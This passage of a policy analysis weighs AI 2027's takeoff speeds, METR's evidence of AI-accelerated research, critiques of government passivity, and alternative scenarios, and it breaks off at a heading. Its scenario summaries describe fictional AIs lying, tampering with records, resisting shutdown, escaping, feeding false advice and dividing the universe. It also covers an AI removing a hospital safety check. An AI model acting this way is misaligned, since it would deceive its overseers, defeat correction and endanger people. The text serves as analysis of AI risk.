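Overall progress speeds up by less than the multiplier because computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. At a multiplier of 1.5, a month-old briefing is still roughly right. But the Oversight Committee votes when the multiplier is about 50. If a member took another month to study Agent-4, two years' worth of overall progress would happen in that time unless the company stopped work.

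### What slows the research down

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates that a superhuman programmer would speed up coding about 100 times but algorithmic progress only about 5 times. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose what to try next. If coding took half of a project's time, for example, making it 100 times faster would only about double the project's speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 5 partly because a company that could write code this quickly could also change which experiments it prioritized.

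Each step toward superintelligence is also harder than the one before. The supplement estimates how long human researchers would need for each step with no help from AI and no increase in the computing power used for training.

| Step | Human researchers alone (median) | Multiplier from start to end of step |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman programmer to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance that no work is needed | 5 to 25 |
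| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 |

Each step would take humans about five times as long as the previous one, but the AI research multiplier grows five- to tenfold per step, so the takeoff doesn't stall. This depends on numbers that nobody can measure yet. At a constant multiplier of 250, the last step would take four and a half months. If a superintelligent researcher sped up research only 50-fold, that step would take almost two years at that rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

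### Eight weeks or almost four years

*AI 2027* describes a nine-month takeoff that starts in March 2027. The table applies to that takeoff both ends of the fivefold range that the scenario presents as plausible.

| Event | As written | Five times faster | Five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials draw up contingency plans | August 2027 | Early April 2027 | April 2029 |
| The committee votes on Agent-4 | October 2027 | Mid-April 2027 | February 2030 |
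| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | Late April 2027 | December 2030 |
| OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent | Two months | 12 days | Ten months |

In the fast version, few of the government scenes could happen. OpenBrain could still give its voluntary briefing in February, before the takeoff, and the President could still telephone the CEO. The security clearances take two months in the story, which is longer than this takeoff. The time between the safety team's memo and the committee's vote would shrink from about a month to about six days, and a newspaper might need that long to verify the memo. Officials would have no time to set up a committee, so OpenBrain's leaders would decide alone, under whatever rules the government had made before March.

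The slow version leaves time for almost every scene, but many would turn out differently. Americans would elect a President in November 2028, around the time OpenBrain announces AGI and before the White House becomes alarmed. Congress could hold hearings and pass a law. A commission as slow as the one on the September 11 attacks could report with two years to spare, and engineers could build the monitoring equipment needed for a treaty with China. Researchers would have about five months to investigate Agent-4 before the vote. With a ten-month lead, the committee's skeptics could hardly argue that a short pause would lose the race.

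These calculations lengthen every stage by the same factor, but real events wouldn't slow down so evenly. A slower takeoff would also give spies more time to work and rival companies more time to catch up, so OpenBrain might lose its lead.

The supplement's forecast allows for slower takeoffs than the fivefold range suggests. Assuming a superhuman programmer in March 2027, its 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. That excludes a takeoff ending in April 2027 but easily includes one ending in December 2030. The median is April 2028, four months later than in the story. Readers who remember only the story's dates may think the forecast gave a much higher probability that governments would have less than a year.

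### How fast AI is improving now

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

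The trend is more certain than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

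Officials can't judge the speed of AI research directly from time horizons, because an AI could complete a very long programming task and still be poor at choosing which program to write. According to Newsroom America, METR also tested models on tasks that require more judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

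The strongest evidence about research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data on training, computing power and benchmark scores, and let them interview staff. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

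Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main benchmark estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that the whole industry has doubled its speed.

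Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. He wants Congress to see the full report. It would help legislators judge whether the speedup will continue, which matters most for their timetable.

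METR's estimate rests on more than what Anthropic's employees think of their own productivity. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The amount of code engineers ship is also an imperfect measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A reader of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that if engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still required as much of that work, they could at most have doubled their output. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or much of the extra code is less valuable.

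### Forecasts that keep moving

The METR assessment changed the minds of several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress to about 1.7 times its ordinary rate, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. At that rate, 51 days' worth of ordinary progress happens during a 30-day deliberation. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at under 4%.

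They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such a researcher is, roughly, an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. Extending current trends in several simple ways gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their more detailed model, which also counts the effect of further automation, gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate. The update was published quickly and warns that it may contain modelling errors.

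Forecast dates for AI takeoff milestones have moved a long way in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. A government that had scheduled its preparations around the December forecast would have thought it had years to spare, but 11 months later the same group was calling for an urgent pause.

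Part of the reason is that forecasters don't know which measurement to extrapolate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. The November update relies most on METR's assessment of a single company.

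The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that all these trends exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times longer than either. Epoch AI, a research group, found that measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and may not extend to other work.

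Naam's figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet run long research projects alone. They are weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because an AI that needs help every hour could still double the speed of the people helping it. The distinction matters to governments because, as long as researchers have to keep stepping in, some people at the company understand what the AI is doing and could tell officials. In the scenario, OpenBrain has largely lost this safeguard by June 2027.

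### The case that organizations set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will suddenly outpace society. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed the world. They object to treating AI as a separate species that acts largely on its own.

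Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three steps: inventing a better AI method, building a useful product with it, and getting people to use the product well. Each happens at its own speed, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Hospitals and armies have even more reason to go slowly, since their mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's large effects on the economy and society to take decades.

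If they are right, the amount of AI progress made while officials deliberate is the wrong thing to measure. A company might make 1,500 days of algorithmic progress during a month of meetings, but little would change outside its datacenters until other organizations had bought the new model, tested it and changed how they worked. Governments control many of those steps through licensing, procurement and safety rules, so officials would have repeated chances to notice a problem and correct it.

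Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep this view but expect AI to go on improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and think most evaluations of it rely too much on tasks with easily verifiable answers. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They also criticize people who use slow institutions as an excuse to change nothing. For example, AI may discover drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, and they want researchers to ask how to speed up the trials too. Because they expect highly capable models to be widely available, they put more weight on making society resilient than on controlling a few companies.

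This view is most convincing about AI's effects on the wider economy. It is less convincing about work inside AI companies, which can give their researchers a new model the day it is ready, without needing a regulator's permission or a customer's trust. Agent-4 works almost entirely inside OpenBrain, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop it from designing its successor. METR's findings partly support both sides, since models still do poorly on judgement but Anthropic's research has apparently doubled in speed.

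*AI 2027* is more open to the criticism in its account of December 2027, when Agent-5 becomes indispensable to most of the government within about a month. Adoption might take a year if officials needed security reviews, training and a period of running the old and new systems together. Agent-5 would still be superintelligent, but its influence would grow slowly enough for someone to question why every department was buying the same advisor.

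### Factories and chips

Skeptics also point out that AI progress depends on physical resources. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on scenario co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two bottlenecks. A shortage of computing power could stop AI from improving quickly, and the time needed to build factories could stop it from changing the economy quickly. With both bottlenecks, takeoff would last decades, as AI got slightly smarter, automated slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and then used the new chips to get slightly smarter again.

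The reply is that research needs few new factories, because smarter researchers can get more out of the chips they already have. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

Faster research doesn't remove the need for factories to build robots and weapons, as AI 2027 accepts. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but countries spend much of 2028 building robots and drones, and in the race ending the AI doesn't kill people until 2030. Officials therefore have more than two years in which a superintelligence exists but still needs humans. In the race ending, they waste that time because they follow the AI's advice on how to use it. A more suspicious government would have a real chance to act during this delay, and a better one if it had kept people who could run factories and power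 plants without AI.

### What officials can do in slower futures

The UK and CFG foresight projects include scenarios in which AI progress takes years or stalls. In one of GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, companies in many industries use capable but specialized AI, profits rise, and workers who fear for their jobs turn against the technology. In another, many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and criminals get AI tools made for them. In the mildest scenario, AI disappoints investors, and businesses struggle to use the systems they have already bought.

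In the first scenario, British ministers could try a retraining program in one region, see whether people found work, and change it before extending it nationwide. They could also consult unions, pass a law and amend it after an election. In the second, police could learn from early crimes and ask other countries for help. The officials in *AI 2027* never get a second try. By the time they could judge whether the security rules of February 2027 have worked, OpenBrain is using an AI two generations newer.

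In slower takeoff scenarios, AI has many owners, so officials can't solve the problem by putting one company under a committee. GO-Science also considered highly capable open models, which anyone can download and no government can recall. Slow progress would give regulators years to prepare for such a release, but they couldn't undo it afterwards, however quickly they acted.

Even in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, which runs to 2030, officials could have about three more years than in *AI 2027*, enough time for Parliament to pass several laws. But the race still takes priority over safety in Take-Off, so the extra years don't guarantee a different choice.

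CFG treats speed as one of many variables. It started with 25 parameters and used a method similar to those that climate scientists and the oil company Shell use for scenarios. Its futures range from a plateau to an intelligence explosion. In a plateau, officials could regulate the AI that people had instead of guessing what the next model might do. But if CFG is right that governments would probably not make AI a top security priority until research sped up, governments with plenty of time would feel little pressure to use that time, and would hurry only once they had much less.

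### Whether AI could speed up government

AI could also speed up officials' work by reading thousands of pages overnight, drafting a treaty in two languages or comparing 50 policy options before a morning meeting. But government has bottlenecks, just as research does. Suppose a decision takes 30 days, with 20 for analysis and drafting and 10 for votes, legal steps and inspections. If AI made the analysis and drafting 100 times faster, the decision would still take just over 10 days. If the company's algorithmic progress were 50 times faster than usual, it would make about 510 days of ordinary progress in that time.

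The government would have to decide in less than 22 hours to limit the loss to 45 days, the same loss as at a multiplier of 1.5. It could do that only by removing most of the steps that take people's time.

Getting people's consent takes time, even with AI advisors. An AI can explain a question to every member of a committee at once, but a majority of them still have to make up their minds. A country can't hold an election every week, and a legislator who votes for a bill five minutes after an AI writes it has hardly consented to its contents. A President could act very quickly by letting an AI decide for him, but he would be giving up the decision that the advice was meant to help him make.

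Legal procedures can also be slow by design. A court that orders a company to shut down a model has to hear the company's side, or a false accusation could be enough to get the model shut down. AI lawyers could prepare both sides' cases in an hour, but the judge would still need time to understand them, and the losing side would want to appeal.

Verification takes longest when people have to inspect something in the physical world or judge evidence that an AI might have falsified. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. At Agent-4's pace, more than ten years' worth of algorithmic progress would happen during a visit of that length. The researchers could have used AI to analyze more of the data, but they would then have needed a reason to trust the AI, which would be hard to find if it came from the company they were checking.

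Trust can't form faster than events allow, since nobody can fully score a five-year forecast until the five years are over.

Governments can do some of this slow work in advance. Legislators could agree now that a company must pause when its research reaches a certain speed. Officials would then only have to confirm that the research had reached that speed. Plan A goes further and holds AI back until people have caught up.

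People can agree on a threshold in advance and still disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's own policy sets one at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a law had required a pause when that threshold was crossed, officials would have learned in November that the pause might have been due in July.

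## Whether governments would be so passive or so capable

Extra time helps only if officials use it. Critics of *AI 2027* disagree about whether its officials do too little or too much, and they often combine four complaints. Some say officials would notice the danger sooner, or that they wouldn't defer to OpenBrain. Others say officials couldn't act as skilfully as they sometimes do in the story, or that the rest of the world wouldn't stand by. These complaints concern different scenes and can conflict, since a less capable government would also be more likely to defer.

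### Whether officials would notice sooner

In *AI 2027*, officials see Agent-2 in February 2027, but the White House isn't alarmed until August, when AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25 times faster. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered how far the government would take charge. One participant thought officials would probably know a lot about progress at American AI companies and something about progress at foreign ones, so a sudden advance was unlikely to surprise them.

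Kokotajlo and colleagues answer this well, because the officials in their scenario know about the models but underestimate them. When AI makes research two or three times faster, officials can dismiss it as equivalent to hiring good personal assistants. In May, "superintelligence" still sounds like science fiction to most of them. Another workshop participant similarly said that the government might not find even a tenfold research speedup attention-grabbing and might wait for a later milestone.

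The officials respond much faster to Agent-2's hacking ability, because they already know what a cyberweapon is. So better access to the companies might not be enough for a government to notice in time. Someone would also have to explain why faster research matters before it has produced anything that looks like a weapon.

### Whether they would defer to the company

In February, the President's tech-industry advisors tell him that nationalizing OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he takes their advice. In July, rival companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the President's support.

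Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the opposite prediction. He expects a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, mainly because he thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the government wouldn't leave it to a startup. He also thinks companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies without the government's help, and that an official chain of command rather than a chief executive should make the hardest decisions.

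He expects officials to change their minds abruptly, as they did about Covid. In early 2020 they paid it little attention, and within weeks much of the country had shut down and Congress was spending trillions of dollars. The government might not need to seize the AI companies, because they could agree to work for it, roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

The two works disagree more about who leads than about dates. The Oversight Committee first meets in October 2027, which is within Aschenbrenner's window, but OpenBrain's leaders sit on it and the company still builds the AI. Officials could also agree with all of Aschenbrenner's reasons and still put off a decision that would upset voters, investors and donors.

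According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

The Trump administration's actions in 2026 fit neither prediction neatly. In May, the President postponed an executive order on AI, and Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributed the delay to industry lobbying. This looks much like the fictional President's decision in February 2027. But Trump signed an order on June 2, less than two weeks after Fortune's report. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, found it almost identical to the leaked draft, except that the voluntary review before a model's release would take 30 days instead of 90. Ball considered the order a fairly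 major win for the people in the administration who care about safety.

The companies still avoided mandatory licensing of AI models, which is probably the kind of rule they would have disliked most. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order states it doesn't authorize such licensing, although it builds some of the machinery that licensing would need.

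The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes an administration struggling to settle on a clear policy. It also reports on a memorandum that requires rigorous testing of AI across the national security agencies, whereas the fictional President relies on OpenBrain's word. So real officials have deferred to industry on whether to regulate it, but they seem less willing to defer on whether the military's own systems work.

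### What the forecasters expected

The workshop's main question was narrower than Aschenbrenner's prediction. Participants were asked to estimate the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming an American developer builds it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. A company project would not count if the company only sent the White House daily reports or only had to hand over a copy afterwards.

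Participants gave their own estimates first, then read each other's reasoning and looked at 35 past American innovations in five groups.

| Type of past innovation | Share that the government led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI systems | 23% |

A model that treated all five groups as equally informative gave a 59% chance of a government-led project. The participants' final average was 34%, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Eight of the eleven participants had raised their estimates because of the historical data, but mostly by small amounts, and discussion changed the estimates little.

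History is a weak guide here because the answer depends heavily on which past cases people compare AI to. The government will probably lead AI development if it resembles a megaproject, but probably not if it resembles earlier AI. The groups of past cases are also small, so one or two different cases could noticeably change a percentage.

The participants' 34% consisted of five possibilities:

- The government coordinates several laboratories (14%).
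- One company builds the AI under a voluntary contract (9%).
- A government laboratory builds it (4%).
- The government nationalizes a company partway through (4%).
- The government legally compels a company to build it (3%).

Four participants thought the government wouldn't want to pick a winner among the companies, which made a consortium more likely. Four pointed out that government laboratories were far behind in computing power and especially in talent. If the government did lead the project, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it.

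These estimates raise a problem for Aschenbrenner, who expects both very fast AI progress and a government project. Four participants thought a tenfold speedup within a few years would make a government project less likely, because the government would be too slow to set one up. But the 34% doesn't directly contradict him. He predicts "some form of government AGI project", and a project that started late, or took over a model after a company had built it, could fit his prediction but not the workshop's definition.

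OpenBrain reaches a tenfold speedup in June 2027, when its contract with the government sets security requirements but gives the government no control over training. The first half of *AI 2027* therefore falls within the 66% of cases in which the government doesn't lead. Participants would not have been surprised by the President's deference, though they may have been wrong.

### Whether they would act so skilfully

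Some readers find the officials too capable. A commenter on *AGI probably not 2027* accepts that the scenario includes some incompetence and industry influence, but finds the executive branch's foresight implausible. The commenter admits that anger about American tariffs might be affecting their judgement.

This complaint applies to August 2027, when officials prepare for a lost lead, a war, a rogue AI and an arms treaty. It applies even more to November in the slowdown ending, when the President merges six AI companies within a few weeks.

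The August plans are easier to defend, because planning for a crisis is much easier than handling one. Governments routinely write plans for wars that never happen. The officials in *AI 2027* also get little benefit from their foresight. They tighten security in February, but China steals Agent-2 before the changes can stop it. One Chinese spy stays in place until August despite the new security clearances, and the plan for a rogue AI covers only an escape.

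The November merger is harder to believe. Two workshop participants doubted that rival companies could work together effectively, and another thought a consortium would be especially complicated to set up if powerful AI came soon. The rivals' leaders agree to the merger, but lawyers would still have to transfer the datacenters, and staff who had been competitors would have to agree on whose methods to use.

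Even an ordinary delay in the merger could change the ending, because OpenBrain needs its rivals' computing power to regain its lead. If the merger had taken six months, DeepCent might have stayed ahead well into 2028. The race ending is easier to believe, partly because it doesn't depend on anyone being this competent.

### States that threaten sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a different kind of government skill. In its deterrence system, each side holds back its AI project because it expects the other would otherwise sabotage it, so neither has to trust the other or care about alignment.

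For this to work, a government must be able to see how close its rival is and to do serious damage. The rival must believe that the government would attack, and that it would stop attacking if the rival slowed down. Otherwise the rival would have no reason to hold back.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, points out that security at the AI projects has to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. This may be possible while training needs many thousands of advanced chips in one place, but that could change.

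A simple calculation shows how likely a rival must think sabotage is before it would hold back. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points, holding back at 0, and being sabotaged at −25. If the chance of sabotage is *s*, racing is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 25*s* on average, so the government should hold back only if *s* is above 80%. At 60%, racing is still worth 25 points. A government that moderately overestimates its own security could therefore race rationally and start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

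In *AI 2027*, the President tries sabotage in February 2027, ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because 40% of China's AI computing power is already in a heavily defended zone with no outside network connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent continues its work. This is only a partial test of the strategy, since the President is retaliating for a theft instead of enforcing a limit he announced beforehand. But once cyberattacks have failed, he has to threaten missile strikes, and a rival may doubt that he would risk a war.

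AI advisors could also make deterrence less stable. Two governments that reasoned perfectly about threats could still go to war if misaligned advisors like Agent-5 gave them false information.

### Four ways a government could respond

The MIRI team compares deterrence with three other responses and rates each on four dangers. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue developing AI with little government intervention. In a "US National Project", the government races to control AI development worldwide, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them to halt it until they are confident it can safely resume.

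| Response | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team considers only the halt acceptable. Its ratings are judgements, and they mostly describe what each response would be like once in place. The team lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but this doesn't affect the four ratings. A government comparing the options would also have to consider how likely each attempt was to fail and what would happen if it did.

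A national project gets the same rating for loss of control as Light-Touch, so replacing a passive government with an active one would not reduce that danger if the active one also raced. It would make misuse less likely, because fewer people would have the models, but it would make war and a lasting dictatorship more likely.

The team also doubts that Light-Touch can last, because it expects governments to become more involved as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. In *AI 2027*, the government starts with a light touch and ends up close to a national project. In the race ending, though, it has taken on the risks of such a project without gaining much control over the AI.

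### Whether the rest of the world would stand still

In October 2027, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the summits achieve nothing. By 2029, the rest of the world is watching the American and Chinese military buildup "in horror", and a year later almost everyone is dead.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. The scenario also includes cures for most diseases by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

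He applies this to the biological attack that ends the race story. Better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, fast testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. Someone with measles infects roughly 15 others on average in a population without immunity, so that number would fall to about 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. Constant monitoring for new viruses would also make it hard to infect the whole world without being noticed. These defenses might not save everyone, but an AI that already had great power might not attack if it thought there was a good chance of failure.

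Buterin says this depends on three conditions. Some local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run their own physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control people's information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

His answer to the last problem is to give anyone facing a superintelligent persuader a second, slightly weaker AI advisor that is loyal to them and checks what they are hearing. Getting everyone to use one quickly would be hard, but if the important decisions all happen within one election cycle, protecting politicians, civil servants and some people inside companies may be enough. He adds that many of these people are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

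Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack if a rival company had an aligned superintelligence. But in the race ending, nobody works out in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for the defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, though he thinks making an AI safe might set a company back by more than that.

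Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied that six months matters less if an AI needs years to build the factories and robots for a takeover. He sees this as a reason not to merge all the companies into one project. His colleague Finnveden pointed out that having several superintelligences doesn't help if they are all misaligned, because they could cooperate against humanity and divide what they won.

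They also disagreed about whether people would notice an AI that deliberately neglected their defenses. Davidson suggested having human experts and the AI separately list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the AI missed an excellent idea, its developers would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that the developers would agree on what the omission meant. He compared them to people who worry about OpenAI's power but can't agree on whether its failure to adopt particular reforms is sinister. When Finnveden said that OpenBrain's staff would have much more influence over their AI if they all supported the effort, Kokotajlo accepted that this would be different. He had been imagining that the leaders trusted Agent-5 and only a few employees were suspicious.

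Real experience gives some reason to doubt that defenders would act in time. In the same discussion, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. The MIRI research agenda is also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

Buterin is most convincing about the years between 2027 and 2030, when a government with an independent AI could build defenses that don't require it to outthink Agent-5, but less so about where that AI would come from. That depends partly on governments, because a President who merges every American AI company into one project also removes the most likely source of independent advice.

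### A branch with a more capable government

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, an alternative version of *AI 2027* written with help from the AI Futures Project, has a somewhat more competent American government. In this version, OpenBrain also has two strong domestic rivals, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down.

Officials start acting earlier because of an accident in early summer 2027, when an AI called Neuro-2 removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software and four patients die. Congress passes a law that requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their models for national security testing, and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI.

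After the Agent-4 memo leaks in October, the President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the department's supervision, so he doesn't have to choose between OpenBrain's researchers and its executives. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 isn't, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Government scientists find the results ambiguous but conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

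The decision comes too late to contain Agent-4, which has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy escapes from China, spreads its own weights online, and offers to help dozens of governments resist American domination. The United States responds with sanctions, but also offers a share of its computing power to countries that accept inspections and limited votes on its Oversight Committee to its closest allies. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Brazil and India, refuse and start using Agent-4.

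In December, Iranian drones strike an American company's datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America continues developing AI. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them to negotiate. America retaliates in a limited way, which denies the misaligned AIs the wider war they had hoped to exploit. The three AIs then agree to divide the universe. People keep Earth and a quarter of space, and the two misaligned AIs get the rest.

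Humanity survives, so this ending is much better than the race ending. The government's competence only partly explains the difference, because alignment is also slightly easier and officials can consult an aligned AI from another company. In the original story, nobody could have run the same test in October, since no aligned model existed.

Other countries do act in this branch, which also complicates the complaint that they are too passive. Many of them make things worse, because a misaligned AI is advising them and they have good reasons to fear America. The defenders Buterin describes need their own trustworthy AI as well as the will to use it.

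### Changing only what officials do

A cleaner test would change only the officials' decisions and keep the technology the same, including the models, their hidden goals, and which alignment methods work. None of the scenarios includes this test, so the results in the table are inferences from their stories.

| Story and date | What officials do differently | Likely effect on the ending |
|---|---|---|
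| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | Put their own evaluators inside OpenBrain | They hear about Agent-4 sooner, but still have to decide what to do |
| *AI 2027*, October 2027 | Two committee members change their votes | Extinction becomes human control, or the reverse |
| Race ending, November 2027 | Refuse Agent-5 more autonomy and accept China's offer of a pause | Extinction may be avoidable |
| Race ending, 2028–2030 | Become suspicious of Agent-5 | Probably still extinction, unless they have an independent AI and control of key factories |
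| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | Make a deal with China instead of racing | Humans survive either way, but China's government may survive too |
| Slowdown ending, 2028 | Return the committee's power to elected institutions | Humans survive either way, but more of them have a say |
| Competing AIs, October 2027 | Leave Agent-4 running and merge the other companies into OpenBrain | The division of space probably becomes an AI takeover |
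| *AI 2040*, 2029 | Refuse the deal with China | Superintelligence arrives around 2030 instead of 2040 |

Officials' decisions matter most before an AI controls the government's sources of information. In *AI 2027*, two changed votes in October achieve more than a much larger shift in officials' views probably could in 2029. Buterin's argument is the main reason to think officials might still change the outcome that late.

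Earlier decisions matter less than they seem to. If the President had nationalized OpenBrain in February 2027, he would have owned the same models, and government managers equally afraid of China might have built Agent-4 on the same schedule. Aschenbrenner's active government and the passive one in AI 2027 could therefore reach the same ending. To avoid it, a government has to change how the project responds to warning signs, whoever owns the project.

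The *AI 2040* result shows the limits of the test. Officials in that scenario control the pace of AI progress, so the test can hold the difficulty of alignment fixed but not the dates when new models arrive.

Good decisions are also not enough. The October vote to slow down leads to Agent-4's shutdown only because researchers then catch it lying.

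## What today's AI can do as an advisor

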